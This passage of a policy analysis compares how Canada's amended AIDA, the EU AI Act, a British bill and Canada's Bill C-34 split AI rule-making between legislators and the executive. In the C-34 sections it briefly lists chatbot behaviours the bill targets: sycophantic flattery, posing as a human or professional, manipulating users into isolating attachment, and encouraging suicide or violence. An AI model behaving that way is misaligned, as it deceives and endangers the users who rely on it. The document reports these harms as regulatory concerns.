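The amendments would have moved the investigative powers from the Minister to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. The commissioner could have demanded documents, entered business premises, copied data, tested systems and ordered audits, and would have published an annual report. The Minister could have asked for an audit, but if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the commissioner would have had to refuse and give written reasons. The commissioner could also have exchanged information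 with other regulators, including those for privacy, human rights and banking.

This partly separated investigation from ministerial control, but the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED. The Minister kept the power to order firms to correct breaches or withdraw a system. The Minister could also choose whether to appoint a commissioner, and would have done the job if there was none. Sookman concluded that the changes did nothing to make the commissioner independent. That is slightly harsh, since the commissioner could have refused an audit, but a commissioner with no protected term might have found it hard to refuse the Minister very often.

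### The Halifax firm under the amended bill

The lawyer for the Halifax firm, whose software ranks job applicants, would have found the amended text much more useful. The software is high-impact because recruitment and hiring are in the first class, so the firm no longer has to assess this itself using a method that had not yet been written. The commissioner can ask for the firm's assessment, but must then give the firm written reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it.

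The amendments also divide the duties between the firm and the employers that buy its software. As the supplier, the firm must assess the software's likely adverse effects, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation, make the software reliable and write a manual for employers. It must also keep a written account of its staff's roles, training and procedures, suited to the size of its business. Employers, who manage the software's operation, must supervise it, collect feedback from users and publish the plain-language description. If the firm runs the software on their behalf, it may have both sets of duties.

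The reporting duty falls on whoever manages the software's operation, which is probably the employer. An employer that reasonably suspects serious harm must investigate and, if it confirms the harm, take the software out of service and report to the commissioner. The amendments do not define serious harm, so it is unclear whether losing a job counts. The Minister's guide gives death and bodily injury as examples, which suggests that it does not. The October outline would also have required employers to report incidents to the developer, but the November text mentions only the commissioner, so the developer might not hear about a fault in its own software.

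The amendments leave other questions open. Six of the eight paragraphs on what the firm must do before first selling a high-impact system refer to regulations. The paragraph on testing does not, so the firm clearly has to test its system, but the paragraph sets no standard for the system to meet. Cabinet would still decide what justifies a gap between men's and women's rankings and set the deadline for software already on the market. The lawyer also knows no more about administrative penalties than before, because the Minister's motions did not change clause 29.

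### What cabinet kept

Under the new clause 36.1, cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. The Minister compared this with the schedules in the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act. Cabinet would have had to take four matters into account:

- the risk of adverse effects on the economy, on society, or on people's health, safety and human rights
- the severity and extent of those effects
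- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately

Most of these factors came from the companion document, but whether people could opt out was no longer among them. That is a pity, because difficulty opting out is one of the better signs that a system needs regulation. A job applicant, for example, can hardly avoid an employer's screening software.

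The October outline had not mentioned any criteria for changing the list. On 12 November Sookman complained that cabinet could designate new high-impact systems with no parliamentary oversight and nothing to guide it, which he called a "structural defect". On 28 November, the day the Minister sent the full text, the industry committee again heard testimony that AIDA had no criteria or guiding principles (House of Commons, 2023). The full text partly answered that complaint, and by 20 December Sookman was calling the four factors "a significant improvement", but he objected that they were not conditions. Cabinet could consider whether another law already regulated a use adequately, find that it did, and add the use anyway. The factors also did not apply to the original seven classes, and no similar principles guided the regulations on firms' duties.

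A duty to consider something is weaker than a limit, but a firm could ask a court to set aside a regulation if cabinet had ignored one of the factors. With these factors and a starting list, AIDA would have come closer to the carbon pricing and firearms laws, but the amendments set no limits on what cabinet could add or remove. If MPs had struck social media from the schedule, cabinet could have restored it the next year without asking them.

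The amendments answered the strongest part of the objection, that MPs could not tell which businesses the bill would cover, but did much less to settle what those businesses would have to do. They left the penalty scheme unchanged and could not make up for the lack of public consultation. The civil liberties coalition ICLMG reported in *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* that 30 organizations and experts had asked the committee to separate AIDA from the privacy bill, consult the public and have AIDA redrafted. Parliament never adopted the amendments, which lapsed with Bill C-27 in January 2025.

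## Other ways to divide the work between Parliament and the executive

The 2023 amendments put AIDA's scope into the bill but let cabinet change it. Other designs divide the work differently, and they can be compared by asking who sets a law's scope, what principles bind whoever writes the detailed rules, who can block a rule, and who enforces it. The answers are roughly these:

| Design | Who sets the scope | Principles for the rule-maker | Who can block a rule | Who enforces |
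|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, 2022 text | Cabinet | Only the Act's broad purposes | Both Houses, after cabinet makes the rule | The Minister and the courts |
| EU AI Act | The legislature, in a list that the European Commission can amend | Conditions for adding and removing uses | The European Parliament or the Council, before the rule takes effect | Mainly national authorities |
| UK private member's bill | Largely a minister | Principles in the statute | Parliament, by withholding approval | Mainly existing regulators |
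| Stronger existing regulators | The laws they already apply | Those same laws | Depends on the law | The regulators |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Cabinet, within definitions in the bill | Several for a new commission, few for cabinet | Both Houses, after the rule is made | The new commission |

### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act defines most of its scope in the legislation itself. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes software that filters job applications, so a firm with such software can find that use by reading the Act.

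The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still change the list without a new law. It can add or modify uses through a delegated act, which is roughly what Canadians call a regulation. According to Mishcon's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, the use must fall within an area already in the annex and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already there. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

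These conditions are stricter than the four factors in Canada's 2023 amendments, which cabinet only had to consider. The Commission would probably need a new law to cover AI that matches people on dating apps, because none of the eight areas includes dating. Under the amended AIDA, cabinet could have added dating apps by regulation.

The Commission must send each delegated act to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member governments. Either can veto the act within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. A veto is hard to get, since the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. Neither body can rewrite the act, but both can vote on it before it takes effect, which MPs cannot do under Canada's ordinary procedure.

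The EU also leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Firms that follow harmonized standards are presumed to comply with the law, according to an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Largely because the standards were running late, the EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before most of the duties would have applied. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

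Europe therefore had a long wait even with a detailed statute. But the EU had to pass another law to get its delay, whereas clause 41 of AIDA would have let cabinet delay the whole Act by doing nothing.

The amending law also gave the Commission more to decide. By 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must adopt delegated acts limiting the AI Act's duties for products that existing safety law covers at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. The EU is delegating more than it did in 2024, but with a deadline and a minimum level of protection, neither of which AIDA's clause 36 had.

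### Parliamentary approval in a British bill

When Sookman testified against AIDA in November 2023, he offered as a better model a British private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond had just introduced. IT World Canada reported that Sookman praised two of the bill's requirements and said, "This is genius." Britain's Parliament had to approve a minister's AI regulations, and the regulations had to follow principles in the bill, such as safety, robustness and transparency about testing. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and Holmes introduced it again in 2025.

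A European delegated act takes effect unless someone objects, but a regulation that requires approval has no effect until Parliament votes for it. Canada could have required approval without creating a new procedure. The federal Interpretation Act already defines the phrase "subject to affirmative resolution of Parliament", and adding those words to clause 36(b) would have required both Houses to approve the criteria for high-impact systems. This short amendment would have answered a good part of the objection.

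A parliamentary vote on the regulations would still have been a modest check. British MPs generally have to accept or reject a regulation whole, and they very rarely reject one. A Canadian government with a majority would nearly always have won the vote. But it would have had to defend its criteria in the House, and MPs would have gone on record for or against them.

The principles are a looser constraint, because the executive can claim that almost any rule promotes safety or transparency. Neither principle helps much in deciding whether to regulate hiring software. The principles are more useful for judging the duties, because a court or an MP can ask whether a testing rule makes a system more robust.

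### Regulators that already exist

Scassa recommended scrapping AIDA, consulting properly and giving existing regulators more money and power. She named the commissioners for competition, privacy and human rights, whose work crosses industries, and the regulators for transportation, health and finance. They could watch high-risk AI in their own fields and experiment with sandboxes. She also suggested the government consider an independent agency, or an existing one with new powers, to oversee a scheme like AIDA's.

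Relying on existing regulators answers the blank-cheque objection fairly well, because they apply laws whose scope Parliament has already debated. A human rights commission can ask whether hiring software discriminates against women without needing a definition of high-impact systems. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner in Britain and British Columbia, told MPs that the British government had chosen this route. She called it a "wait-and-see approach", IT World Canada reported.

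But existing laws leave gaps. Provincial law governs most Canadian workplaces, so the federal human rights commission could not deal with most of the employers that buy the Halifax firm's software. Human rights commissions also depend heavily on complaints, which rejected applicants may not know to make, as ISED warned. Regulators would need new powers to fill these gaps, and Parliament would again have to choose how much detail to put in the statute.

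An independent agency would remove the conflict between promoting AI and policing it, which was Scassa's main worry about the Minister. But it would not settle the Act's scope. An agency with the powers in AIDA's clause 36 would have the same open-ended discretion as cabinet, and voters could not remove its members at an election.

### Bill C-34 and its 50 deferred decisions

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create an independent agency of this kind in Canada, the Digital Safety Commission, to write and enforce many of the bill's rules. Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, tabled the bill on 10 June 2026. It would regulate social media services and AI chatbots, and restrict social media accounts for people under 16. It is not a general AI law. The chatbot rules would not cover the Halifax firm's software, because it ranks applications and does not converse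 with anyone.

The objection to AIDA was raised against C-34 within a day. In *The Law to Be Named Later*, Geist counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves until after it passes, 19 for cabinet and 31 for the commission. AIDA had only 19 regulation-making powers, but C-34 is far longer, at nearly 100 pages, and the commission's 31 decisions include small matters such as how a company must publish notice of a penalty.

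Geist's better point was that the bill, as written, applies to no social media service. The same is true of chatbots. A chatbot service would come under the law once it had a "significant number of users", and cabinet would set that number, the types of service and the method of counting. Cabinet could also designate a smaller service, but only if satisfied that it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. AIDA left "high-impact system" undefined in much the same way, although C-34 does at least define a chatbot.

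One MP defended leaving matters to regulations by saying that a bill addressing every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, called this implausible. He is clearly right about user thresholds, which take one line to write. The text of the EU's Digital Services Act sets the threshold for the largest platforms at 45 million monthly users.

Regulations could also narrow or expand the chatbot rules. Cabinet could exclude from the definition any system that "exclusively serves a purpose" named in regulations, while the commission could add to the harmful behaviours that operators must guard against. The definition covers systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as Geist pointed out in *Everything All At Once*.

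Cabinet's power to narrow the definition is more limited than it appears. A bank's customer-service chatbot may serve one purpose exclusively, but ChatGPT plainly does not, so cabinet could hardly use this power to exempt it. Cabinet could more easily leave a service out by setting a high user threshold for its type.

The power to add behaviours is wider, because the bill sets no test for how harmful a new one must be. But if MPs leave out sycophancy, AI's tendency to flatter and agree with users, the commission could add it without waiting years for another Act. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further to address sycophancy. Adding a behaviour is a much better use of delegated power than deciding whether the law applies to anyone.

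### What C-34 puts in the statute

MPs can judge far more of C-34's chatbot regime than they could of AIDA's duties. Under House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the operator of a regulated chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that it communicates any of seven defined kinds of harmful content, such as content that incites violence
- make it break off when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available
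- reduce the risk that it poses as a human being or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an isolating attachment, or encourages suicide or violence
- publish a digital safety plan that assesses these risks and describes the measures against them

Once cabinet had set the user threshold, operators would owe most of these duties even if the commission never made a regulation. Geist, who opposes much of the bill, called the chatbot duties reasonable. But operators would also have to take any further measures that regulations prescribe, the same kind of catch-all as in AIDA's 2023 amendments. The bill lists factors, such as size and resources, for judging whether a social media company has done enough about harmful content, but it lists none for chatbot operators.

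C-34's penalties are much clearer than those in AIDA, which set no cap on administrative penalties. Geist puts C-34's cap at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. For offences by operators, the bill itself sets a maximum fine of $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

Cabinet would appoint the commission's three to five full-time members for terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause, a protection that AIDA's commissioner lacked. But the commission would write rules, investigate breaches, impose penalties and decide which platforms are exempt from the under-16 restriction. Until it had a chair and two other members, the chair alone could exercise all its powers. privacylawyer.ca's *"Online Harms" is back* (2026) adds that the new privacy law would extend the commission's role to data protection. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports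 that in November 2026 the digital rights group OpenMedia urged MPs to make the commission more independent.

Unlike AIDA, C-34 also requires consultation by law. The commission must publish each proposed regulation in the *Canada Gazette* and give interested people a reasonable chance to comment. For rules on design features for children, age checks and a few other subjects, it must also consult the Privacy Commissioner and, if it does not follow a recommendation, explain why.

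These safeguards are weakest for the most important decisions. The duty to publish drafts applies only to the commission, so cabinet could set the user thresholds under its ordinary directive, with the usual exemptions. The duty to consult the Privacy Commissioner does not cover new harmful behaviours or the extra measures that chatbot operators must take, even though people tell chatbots very private things.

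The bill does better on extending the law to new categories of online service. Cabinet can add a category only after the commission has studied it, reported that it poses a significant risk to children and recommended the change. This is close to the EU's approach, and it is hard to see why the drafters did not attach similar conditions to the chatbot exclusions.

### The government's reasons and the bill's progress

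The government's reasons resemble those it gave for AIDA. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* promises a law "flexible to allow for ongoing innovation and changing technologies", with independent oversight like that in Britain, the EU and Australia. Supporters also stress urgency. In the Government of Canada's announcement (2026), Lianna McDonald of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that "too many lives have been sacrificed".

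Urgency is again a weak reason for leaving the substance until later. According to Geist, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and producing the rules would probably take 12 to 18 months or more. More detail in the bill would shorten some of that work.

After three days of debate in October, the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. Miller said he was open to changes, but the government has a majority and can decide which ones pass.

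Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary proposed an amendment to the bill that would improve the division of work by requiring safety plans to deal with "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards". MPs would then choose the problems that companies must address, and the commission could work out the methods. She also advised delaying the under-16 restriction until the commission can review safety plans and grant exemptions. Under the current draft, platforms might have to check millions of users' ages before anyone can exempt them.

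### No general AI statute

Canada could also do without a general AI law, which is roughly where federal policy now stands. Privacy and online safety laws are a major pillar of the government's "AI for All" strategy of June 2026. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada should next connect existing rules, including foreign ones, rather than write another AIDA.

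Their case is mainly about cost. They argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies adopt its rules, and that 85% of its technology firms have fewer than ten employees and no compliance team. They suggest letting an assessment from one country count in another, testing systems jointly against several countries' rules and sharing documentation templates. They still want Canada to write its own rules on subjects such as online harms, Indigenous data and banking.

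The cost argument is sensible, but there are fewer rules in force to coordinate than they suggest. They describe the EU AI Act as fully in force, but its main high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Canada also has no requirement that a foreign assessment could satisfy. The Halifax firm, which sells only in Canada, might never need an assessment.

Coordination avoids the blank-cheque objection without really answering it. If Parliament passes no AI statute, cabinet doesn't gain the coercive power AIDA would have given it to decide who has duties and which breaches lead to penalties. But ministers have more discretion over whether to act. They can choose which foreign standards to endorse, which regulators to strengthen and which gaps to leave, mostly through agreements and guidance that MPs cannot amend. Without a bill, MPs also cannot debate a clause on hiring software, and the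 firms that sell it have no special federal rules to follow.
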